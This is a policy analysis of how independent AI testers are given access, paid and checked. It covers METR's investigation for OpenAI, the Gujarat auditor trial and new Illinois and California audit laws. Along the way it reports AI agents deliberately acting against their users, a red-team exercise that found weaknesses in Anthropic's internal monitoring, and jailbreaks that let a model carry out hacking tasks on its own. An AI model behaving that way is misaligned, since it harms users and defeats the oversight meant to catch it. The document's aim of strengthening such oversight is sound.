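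A competitor's model would have removed the conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to send the competitor confidential transcripts. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own machines could have rechecked a sample without that risk. It would probably have made many errors too, but they would have been less likely to favour Sol.

#### Who could edit the report

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public report, and METR paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. METR states on the first page that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Other testers should include a similar statement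 so that readers know whether the tester thinks the missing material matters.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR acknowledged in a footnote that it depends on good relations with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It wrote that these considerations affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims.

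I'd-rather-not-say findings are hard to detect from outside, so this admission is valuable.

The report's facts are probably sound, since many of them embarrass OpenAI, but a tester that no longer needed OpenAI might have worded them less gently.

### What AEF-1 requires

Testers have tried to set minimum terms of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, released a standard called AEF-1 in late 2025. Speakers from METR, SecureBio and the research institute RAND were on the programme for the Forum's public launch, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, and METR contributed to the standard. It is therefore the testers' own view of what they need. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, AEF-1 has five main requirements, and METR's investigation met them unevenly:

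- **Access:** The tester must at least be able to put questions of its own choosing to the model, and ideally can examine the model's internals. METR could question GPT-5.6 Sol but not the prototype behind most of the attack.
- **Computing:** The tester needs enough to explore and to repeat tests. METR had enough, thanks to OpenAI.
- **Time:** The tester needs long enough for a thorough assessment. Six days was short, and METR lists several analyses it had no time to check carefully.
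- **Independence:** The tester decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results. METR chose its methods, but it negotiated the scope and OpenAI could redact the report.
- **Transparency:** The tester discloses its methods. METR did this well, including its sampling, its error-prone AI analysts and the limits of its data.

The access requirement suits an ordinary model test better than an incident investigation, which relies more on records of what the agents did than on new conversations with them. The shortfall on independence is harder to excuse.

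AEF-1 also applies to one evaluation at a time and assumes the tester already has access. Adan and colleagues also ask whether a tester can choose its targets without the provider's approval, keep testing as new models appear, and attack a system without risking its access. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government institutes, and found that testers who designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data or model access never achieved more than partial independence. This result partly follows from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to repeat and sustain tests, but it still describes METR's position at OpenAI fairly well.

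### Does access end after bad news?

A developer that dislikes a finding can decline to work with the tester again. METR's record in 2026 is somewhat reassuring. In March it published the results of a three-week exercise in which a staff member attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In May it published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report, according to METR's list of its work. The same month, its Frontier Risk Report described 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all supplied internal models and non-public information for the report.

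OpenAI then let METR evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol before launch and investigate the Hugging Face attack. Both companies therefore kept working with METR after it reported its findings, Anthropic after March and OpenAI after May. The OpenAI case is better evidence that a tester's findings don't end its access, because Anthropic may have agreed to the May work before it saw the March results. But the possibility of losing access can affect a report even if the developer never withdraws it, as METR's footnote shows. A tester that did lose access might also be unable to explain why, if its contract makes the terms confidential. METR is well known, so a company that dropped it would attract attention, but a small tester has less protection. Charitable funding is also unpredictable, which is one reason Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* proposes that developers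 pay into a common fund.

METR responds by refusing company money, disclosing the conflicts it can't remove and describing the terms it works under. It also got better terms for the Frontier Risk Report than in August. Companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared but, by METR's account, had "no editorial control". *Embedded Assessments* suggests rotating evaluators to keep them from growing too close to a company, though rotation would not help if the whole organisation wants to be invited back.

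Developers defend reviewing reports before publication by saying that they have secrets to protect and that testers can get facts wrong. OpenAI points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after its review. The worry about leaks is reasonable, and METR has partly addressed it. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. The most sensitive projects get codenames, and only the researchers directly involved can see details of unreleased models. Secrecy can justify removing a technical detail, but it is a poor reason to give a developer a say over a report's emphasis and tone.

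Giving a tester access also takes work. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* who was familiar with an early METR collaboration recalled that Anthropic was rebuilding its systems at the time, which made it hard to keep the model running for METR, and that both sides kept changing their contact people. The commenter proposed that if at least ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR must be able to use it too. Under this rule, the company would no longer decide on access for each model, and METR could also test models that are never released. But the commenter expected companies to enforce the rule on themselves through public agreements, so a company could still abandon it. The rule also would not give METR the right to publish its findings.

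## The Gujarat experiment: assigning and paying auditors differently

METR acknowledged that its dependence on AI companies had affected its judgement calls, but nobody could measure by how much. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat measured this kind of influence on pollution auditors by repeating the auditors' readings at the same chimneys and drains. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared two ways of hiring these auditors over two years at 473 industrial plants.

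### Auditors hired by the plants

Gujarat's audits began after farmers sued the state government in 1995 over factory waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, an organisation that helped pay for the experiment. The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering outside audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. An auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a yearly report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

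Gujarat's rules for auditors were strict on paper, but they weren't enough while plants still chose and paid their own auditors. Every audit team had four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm had to leave a plant after three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Proposals for AI auditing include similar requirements, such as vetted staff and rotation.

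A proper audit of a textile factory, the typical plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both auditors and plants told the researchers that some reports sold for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or 200 to 300 dollars. At those prices many auditors can't have taken all the required readings. The regulator didn't trust the reports and gave them only a cursory look. According to a Harvard teaching case (Pande 2016), manufacturers went to court, complaining that the programme was useless because the regulator had never used the reports. In 2010 the court kept the programme and ordered the regulator to use the data.

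### Four changes at once

The trial took place around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Chance put 233 plants under a new arrangement for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new arrangement differed in four ways:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
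- Staff from engineering colleges remeasured a random 20 percent of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same spots. The colleges never audited plants of this class themselves. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

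To score an auditor's accuracy, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the college's for each pollutant. They divided it by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings, a measure of how widely those readings varied. They averaged the results separately for six water measures and three air pollutants, then averaged those two figures. A score of zero meant the auditor and the college agreed.

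The pool's money came from the study's own funds, so the trial didn't test whether polluters would pay into a pool or what influence they would want in return.

### How many failing plants had passed

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system. The auditors there did not expect these visits, and the results did not affect anyone's pay, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with a second team's findings under both arrangements.

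The legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent did. About 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges'. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if auditors were inventing numbers that would pass without looking too good. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, so the auditors were probably cutting measurement costs as well as pleasing clients.

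At plants under the old system, the colleges found 56 percent of readings across all pollutants within the limits, while auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. Under the new arrangement, this gap shrank to about 5 points, a fall of roughly 80 percent. Some false reporting continued. For dust, 39 percent of auditors' readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges'.

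Part of the gap may not have been the auditors' fault. Plants knew the audit dates in advance and could have switched on their pollution controls for the day, whereas the colleges arrived without warning. But plants in both groups could have done this, so it can't easily explain why the gap was so much smaller in one group.

Better auditors might also have volunteered for the new arrangement, but several firms worked under both, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new terms. This is the most useful finding for designing a testing regime, because it suggests that the terms changed the reports even when the auditor stayed the same. It is a little less secure than the main result, because when the researchers compared the same firms' readings with the colleges', the estimate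 was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.40. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

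*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, reports a 28 percent reduction in air and water pollution. In the original paper, the reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the estimate for air was too small to distinguish from zero.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had much more to fear from an honest audit report than other plants did. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of the resulting actions were closure notices or orders to cut off its utilities. For plants less than 50 percent over the limit, the figure was under 10 percent.

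The researchers tentatively estimate the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that these estimates depend on strong assumptions and leave out some of the cost of cutting pollution.

### Which change mattered?

Nobody knows how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new arrangement got all the changes together. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and the researchers doubted that some would work alone. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money or give some of it back to the plant. If someone checks their work but the plant still hires them, they still benefit from a reputation for leniency. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements has little reason to take them.

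The trial offers some evidence that the bonus mattered. Reported pollution under the new arrangement had been falling through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. But no group went without the bonus for comparison, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump. Rechecking may also have mattered. Auditors who had recently had a reading unexpectedly rechecked at a plant under the old system reported more accurately at such plants afterwards. The trial produced no separate evidence for random assignment or the central pool, the two features that proposals for AI most often borrow.

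About 30 percent of plants in each group filed no audit report in a given year, even though the regulator could legally close them for it. The researchers followed the scheme for only two years and thought its benefits might fade, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors they were checking.

### After the trial

The board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking in 2012. The High Court, which had created the scheme, did not agree until 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can pick who audits a plant. Plants pay a fixed price.

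The rechecks had not started by 2019. Officials reviewed the reports at their desks and did not send anyone to remeasure. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable". None of the officials gave a reason, but 3ie suspected a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Gujarat thus left out the one part that would have shown whether the rest was still working. The new procedure survived, but its effect on honesty is unknown because neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports any new measurement of the auditors' accuracy since the reform.

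Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but changed nothing. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) later issued national Environment Audit Rules that require random assignment of auditors to projects. However, the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still lists audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's duties. If that clause lets companies pick their auditors in practice, it could undo much of the reform. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* calls for pooled payment, rotation and real penalties, and notes that nearly one in five posts at the national pollution regulator were vacant in May 2025.

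### What carries over to AI

The 80 percent figure probably doesn't carry over to AI testing, because Gujarat's old system was close to a market in fake paperwork and almost any serious reform would have looked good by comparison. AISI and METR, which publish findings that embarrass developers, start from a much better position. The more general lesson is that the same auditor may report differently depending on who hires, pays and checks it. Duflo and colleagues believe this conflict of interest exists in every market where the audited firm picks the auditor, though they caution that their results may not hold in other sectors.

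AI testers such as METR depend on developers more for access than for fees, and paying them from a central pool would not change that. A plant in Gujarat had to use the auditor it was assigned, but an AI developer can usually refuse a tester it dislikes. For assignment to work in AI, developers would have to admit whichever tester they were assigned and give it the same access as one they chose themselves.

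Random assignment also needs enough testers to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year of the trial. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full time to assess frontier AI, with METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, at 15 to 20. These organisations also specialise. SecureBio's biologists, for example, would be unsuitable for testing whether a model deceives its users. A draw for one kind of risk might therefore include only two or three testers, and with two, last year's tester would be chosen again half the time. Random assignment would still help, because the developer could no longer drop a tester for writing a harsh report.

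A new tester also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complicated audits like this. An AI tester could stay with the same developer for two or three years, and the developer would be unable to shorten or extend the assignment.

#### Rechecking without a chimney

Two competent laboratories will roughly agree on how much ammonia is in a bottle of wastewater, but two teams attacking the same weapons filter may get completely different results. Brundage and colleagues report that slight differences in the model version or the timing of requests can substantially change a result, and that providers sometimes swap in a weaker model when their servers are overloaded.

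A second team could recheck a simple count reasonably well if it had the same version of the system and full records of the first test. Suppose the first tester reports one failure in 300 forbidden requests, and the second team counts nine in 300 fresh requests of the same kind. If the filter's true failure rate were the same in both tests, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about one time in fifty, which is a good reason to question the first tester about its result.

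Attacks by experts are harder to recheck. A second team can easily confirm a reported jailbreak by trying it. But if the first team found nothing and the second finds a jailbreak, the first may have been lenient, less skilled or unlucky. One such case proves little about the first team, and a pattern of missed jailbreaks, which would be stronger evidence, could take years to emerge when there are so few tests.

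Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative to backchecks, in which whoever commissions the inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. This might suit AI better than pollution. A regulator could have a developer weaken the tester's copy of a filter so that it lets through harmful requests in Portuguese, and see whether the tester notices. The developer would have to keep the change secret, and might not want to if it liked the tester. But planting a flaw gives the regulator a correct answer known in advance, which AI testing otherwise lacks.

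A bonus for accuracy would also need careful design. Paying testers for each flaw they find would encourage them to list many trivial ones. A bonus for finding planted flaws would be closer to the method used in Gujarat.

Rechecks would also take up scarce staff time. In Gujarat, colleges that did no business with the plants carried them out. For AI, AISI and CAISI could recheck a sample of private testers' work, much as inspectors do with financial auditors. This might be a better use of a small government team than lightly testing every new model, provided there are enough private testers to do the first round.

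Accurate reports may also change little if nobody acts on them. Gujarat's dirtiest plants had reason to fear disconnection, whereas AISI could not stop the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI did fix the flaws it heard about, so honest reports are useful even without penalties. But a company under more commercial pressure might fix fewer of them.

### Other ways to choose and pay testers

The most detailed plan for a pooled fund, published in Tech Policy Press, would have developers contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, each leading company would contribute about 10 to 50 million dollars. AISI's budget was £66 million a year, so contributions from a handful of companies could pay for a good deal of testing. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as a tester, and select and pay testers for each job. The plan also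 includes rotation of testers, a protected channel for reporting interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate.

The plan is open to an obvious objection because it would start with the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, as convener and first funder. Companies that can stop contributing have influence over the fund even if they never mention a particular tester. An independent board and a legal duty to contribute would both help. According to the plan, independent management should ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. A single fund could also make the whole field test in the same way, so any blind spot in its approved methods would affect every developer's results.

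A regulator could run the pool instead, which would come closest to the Gujarat trial. It could compel companies to pay and, with the right law, to give testers access. But a government that wants its AI industry to grow may not want strict testers, and Gujarat's government was keen on industrial growth. American critics already worry about political favouritism in decisions about AI releases. Assigning testers would give a regulator another way to favour a company, though drawing them at random from a public list would limit this.

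Whoever runs the pool must also set the fee. The Gujarat researchers could calculate it from the regulator's price list for samples, but nobody has a comparable list for attacks on AI safeguards. If the fee is too low, testers will run a few automated checks and stop. Paying by the day encourages them to take longer than they need. Legislation in Illinois and California also includes rules on auditors' fees.

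Insurers have a more direct interest in accuracy, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues call them natural candidates to pay auditors. Germany offers a precedent. After a brewery's steam boiler exploded there in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the TÜV inspection companies. But AI disasters could hit many policyholders at once, and insurers have little history to use in setting premiums. An insurer also cares mainly about losses it has agreed to cover. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, others bear most of the loss from a $100 billion catastrophe. Tech Policy Press therefore wants stronger liability law alongside insurance.

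Brundage and colleagues also suggest that large customers in high-stakes or regulated sectors could pay for testing. A hospital has good reason to find out whether a model gives wrong doses, but much less reason to pay for tests of whether strangers can use it to make a weapon. Each customer would also prefer to let another customer pay for the tests and then read the report.

The least ambitious option is for developers to keep paying but have someone else choose the tester at a set price, as Gujarat has done since 2015. This needs no new fund, and an accreditation body with a list of qualified testers could assign them at random. Developers would object, with some justification, to showing their secrets to an organisation that also works for a competitor. They could be allowed to reject a tester for a specific, published conflict of interest, but not for being too harsh.

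Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any of these payment models yet, because there is so little evidence. There are too few frontier developers to repeat the Gujarat trial by randomising companies. A fund or regulator could still randomise assignments, by choosing half of each tester's assignments by lot and telling the tester in advance that a second team will recheck those. If testers reported more flaws in that half, this would be evidence for rechecking, the part of the Gujarat reform that the state never put into practice.

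## State laws in Illinois and California: who may audit an AI developer

A court requires factories in Gujarat to accept outside auditors. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to put a similar duty on large AI developers, and in September California enacted two laws about the auditors. All three laws let developers choose and pay their auditors, an arrangement that failed badly in Gujarat.

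| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Large developers need a yearly outside audit | Auditors can apply for a state designation | Auditors must join a public register |
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | Yes | No | No |
| Who vets the auditor? | Nobody | A state agency, using criteria it has yet to write | Nobody beforehand, but the agency can remove an auditor later |
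| Key date | Audits from January 2028 | Criteria due by January 2028 | Registration compulsory from January 2029 |

### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to have an auditor if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and if it and its affiliates took in over $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later fine-tuning counts towards the computing total. The law does not cover a developer that stays under the computing threshold by training more efficiently, even if its model is equally dangerous.

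A company above both thresholds must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, what it does in response, how it prevents theft of the model, and how it handles risks from models used only inside the company. The same section of the law requires a public report with each new model and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor checks compliance with everything in that section, but not with the rules on reporting incidents or protecting whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

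A risk counts as "catastrophic" here only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition probably excludes a jailbreak that helps a human hacker step by step, but it could cover the jailbreaks AISI found in GPT-5.6 that let the model work through long hacking tasks by itself.

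The law itself does not require anyone to test a safeguard. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that, before any release, its weapons filter will block at least 99 percent of the requests in an internal test, while another promises only "mitigations appropriate to the risk". If the first developer launches with a filter that blocks 90 percent, the auditor should report a deviation. The second can launch with the same filter and pass the audit, provided somebody judged the filter appropriate and recorded that judgment. Developers therefore have a reason to promise less. Frameworks are public, so customers and journalists can compare them and complain about vague ones, but a company may prefer those complaints to a documented breach.

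The law requires a developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and to state in its report on each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer may lawfully report that they were not involved at all. But if it promises in its framework that outsiders will attack the filter before each launch, it breaks the law by skipping that step, and the auditor should notice.

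The yearly timetable also suits an audit of procedures better than a test of a system, because a developer could release several models and change a filter many times between audits. A "substantially modified" model needs a new public report, but the developer decides which modifications are substantial, using the process described in its own framework. Loosening the filter's threshold for the chemistry students might never require a new report.

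### Who may do the Illinois audit

The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has worked with a couple of such experts could probably meet this requirement. The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase familiar from financial auditing. Frontier AI has no comparable body of rules yet, so even a careless auditor could claim to have met this requirement.

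No state body approves auditors in advance. The developer is the first to judge an auditor's competence, when it picks a firm. The attorney general could argue in court that an audit fell short of the law, but by then the developer would already have its report and might be close to getting the next one.

The conflict-of-interest rules bar a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. They also forbid making the payment or its amount depend on the results. The first rule should exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer, or an audit start-up in which the developer has invested. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether free computing credits, like the $400,000 worth that METR used at OpenAI, would count as one or as ordinary compensation.

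A larger gap is that a developer can decide whether to rehire an auditor based on this year's results. It could pay in full for a harsh report and then hire a more lenient auditor the next year. Illinois doesn't require auditors to rotate, bar them from later taking a job with the developer, or send a second team to recheck their work. It requires less vetting and rotation than Gujarat did even before its reform.

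One advantage of the Illinois law is that the public will see at least part of each report. A lenient auditor risks embarrassment if a model causes harm a few months after a clean audit. Whether that risk is enough to discourage leniency depends on how much of the report is left unredacted.

### What the auditor and the public may see

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. This improves on the voluntary arrangements in which METR and AISI work, because the developer can't decline. But the law grants access to "materials" and doesn't mention interviews with staff or use of the model. An auditor who wants to test the weapons filter with 300 requests would have to argue that this is necessary for checking compliance.

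For security, the developer may also restrict note-taking, require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and forbid the auditor to copy, keep or remove anything. These rules are reasonable, since a leaked description of a filter's weaknesses would help attackers. However, an auditor who leaves without notes can't easily defend a disputed finding a year later, and anyone rechecking the audit would have little to work from.

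The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority
- the names of the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages such conflicts
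- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

The assessment of internal controls may be the most useful part, since it should catch problems such as a salesperson being able to have the weapons filter switched off.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow.

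The attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency can ask for access to the report, but the developer may apply the permitted redactions before sharing it. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model remains in use, plus five years. The law exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently thought the state might obtain one, perhaps through a lawsuit. It would have been simpler to require developers to send the full report to the attorney general from the start.

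Anthropic has proposed giving outside evaluators stronger rights than Illinois gives auditors. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a briefing for California legislators, quotes a policy framework the company released in June. Under the framework, evaluators would get access to a developer's most capable models and publish their own review, including whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. They could also publish other concerns, even about the developer's conduct during the review, as long as they protected confidential information. An Illinois auditor has no such right to publish. It could write in its report that a proposed redaction would mislead readers, but the developer prepares the public copy.

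### Fines, and the case for the Illinois law

A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is trivial. The law sets no penalty for an auditor that signs a false report, and a bad audit doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model.

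Because breaking the framework is itself a violation, an honest auditor may give the attorney general evidence for a fine. That gives audits some force but also gives developers another reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

Supporters nevertheless have a good case, because before this law a developer could publish an impressive safety framework and no outsider had a legal right to check whether anyone followed it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that neither California nor New York had an equivalent audit requirement. At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker argued that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. The bill passed the state's House unanimously, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability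 bill*. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it publicly, perhaps partly because the burden is light.

The law also allows a developer to comply instead with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. The federal rules must require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. A future federal system for licensing auditors might qualify.

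### California's voluntary designation

California had tried several times to require audits. An early version of its 2025 frontier AI law would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, and an early version of its law on companion chatbots had a similar clause. Legislators removed both clauses before the bills passed. By July 2026 California still had no law requiring an independent audit of an AI system, and the Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who could perform the audits.

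SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, attempts to supply some of those rules. It creates a category of auditor, the independent verification organization (IVO), which the state designates as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. This designation is the closest any of the three laws comes to accreditation. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must develop application requirements and criteria by 1 January 2028, but the law sets no date for the first designation.

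Applicants will have to submit their qualifications, the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, and documents that let the agency check their claims. When writing its criteria, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. The agency must also draw on existing audit standards where practicable and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Including competitors should stop any one company from writing the criteria to suit itself, although they might all prefer criteria that are easy to meet.

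An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. But if every auditor in a market cuts corners, the market rate can be too low to pay for an honest audit, as it was in Gujarat.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. They have to take account of:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
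- material misrepresentations in an application, audit report or required disclosure
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- poor documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is a welcome entry on this list, because an auditor that has examined several developers would be an attractive target for thieves. But these grounds will have little effect unless someone checks whether they apply, and the law doesn't provide for rechecking an IVO's work. After its first year, an IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report summarizing its methods and any changes in governance or funding that affect its independence. The report might show that an IVO had become dependent on one developer, but it wouldn't show whether the IVO's tests had missed anything.

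Developers do not have to hire an IVO, but the law gives them a modest incentive to be audited. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could use the audit to argue that it took care, and the injured person could reply that the audit was shallow or out of date, or that the developer ignored it. The clause refers to the fact that an audit took place, so courts will have to decide how much weight the findings deserve.

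State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argued that independent experts can adapt standards to changing technology more easily than legislators can. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI. Voluntary designation could help even if few developers use it at first. An Illinois developer choosing an auditor in 2028 could look for one that the California agency has already examined and designated, if any exist by then.

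### California's compulsory register

AB 1405, signed the same day, applies to many more auditors but subjects them to less scrutiny. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered AI audit as an audit of internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law.

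This definition leaves unclear which safeguard testers it covers. A non-profit that attacks a chatbot for research probably isn't doing a covered audit. But if a developer promises in its framework that its weapons filter will meet a certain standard, California law requires it to follow that framework. A tester hired to check the filter might then be examining a system needed for compliance, and if so would have to register even if unpaid. The agency can adopt regulations and should clarify this before 2029, because testers as small as Apollo Research can't handle much legal uncertainty.

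To register, an auditor gives its contact details, the laws under which it works, any accreditations it holds and a description of its services in at most 500 words. It also submits a standard operating procedure that lists the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes this information with a registration number, which the auditor must show in its advertising. The website must also state prominently that registration isn't an endorsement. The law doesn't require the agency to check an applicant's competence before issuing the number.

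The rules for registered auditors are more demanding than the application. An auditor may not audit its own work, so a firm that helped build the weapons filter can't audit it. An audit team must collectively have the necessary knowledge and skills. The auditor must keep the documents that support its results for at least ten years, which would make a later recheck possible. It must also describe any material gaps in the evidence or access it had. If the developer showed the auditor a written policy but not the filter's logs, the auditor should say so in its report. This disclosure requirement is one of the best provisions in any of the three laws, because shallow access does the most damage when readers don't know about it.

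AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the company it audited but doesn't require anyone to publish it, so those readers may never see it. It also doesn't give the auditor a right to see anything. Illinois has stronger rules than California on access and publication, but weaker rules on the auditor's conduct. A developer based in one state and audited in the other won't necessarily benefit from both states' rules.

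People can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the law protects an auditor's employees from retaliation if they do. After an investigation, the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer it to the attorney general. The auditor first gets written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

The law deems licensed accountants to meet its requirements on independence, competence and the content of reports if they follow their profession's own code and standards. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This is reasonable for an audit of internal controls, which accountants already know how to do, but less reassuring for a safeguard test, because an accountant's licence is little evidence that its holder can break a weapons filter.

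### What legislators removed

Both California laws began as different and in some ways stronger bills. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models and applications. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

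This presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification voluntarily. It would also have made lenient certifiers more valuable, because a developer free to pick its certifier could have bought protection from lawsuits along with the certificate. The person harmed would then have had to show what was wrong with a test they might never have been allowed to read. Legislators were right to drop the presumption, given how little anyone knows about the reliability of AI certifiers.

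Fathom, an organisation that promotes the IVO model, sponsored the bill, which stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee in 2025. By 5 January 2026, it had become a plan for a state commission that would designate IVOs, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The version that the Assembly committee reviewed in July would also have required the commission to write two levels of standards for AI systems, a lower one for compliance with state law and a higher one to identify systems that went well beyond it. That committee's amendments added the clause about an audit's limited weight in court.

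The final law has neither the commission nor the two levels. It calls on the agency to set criteria for judging auditors, but does not specify what result an AI system should achieve. An IVO will be able to report that a filter let through one forbidden request in 300, but California will have no standard for whether that rate is acceptable.

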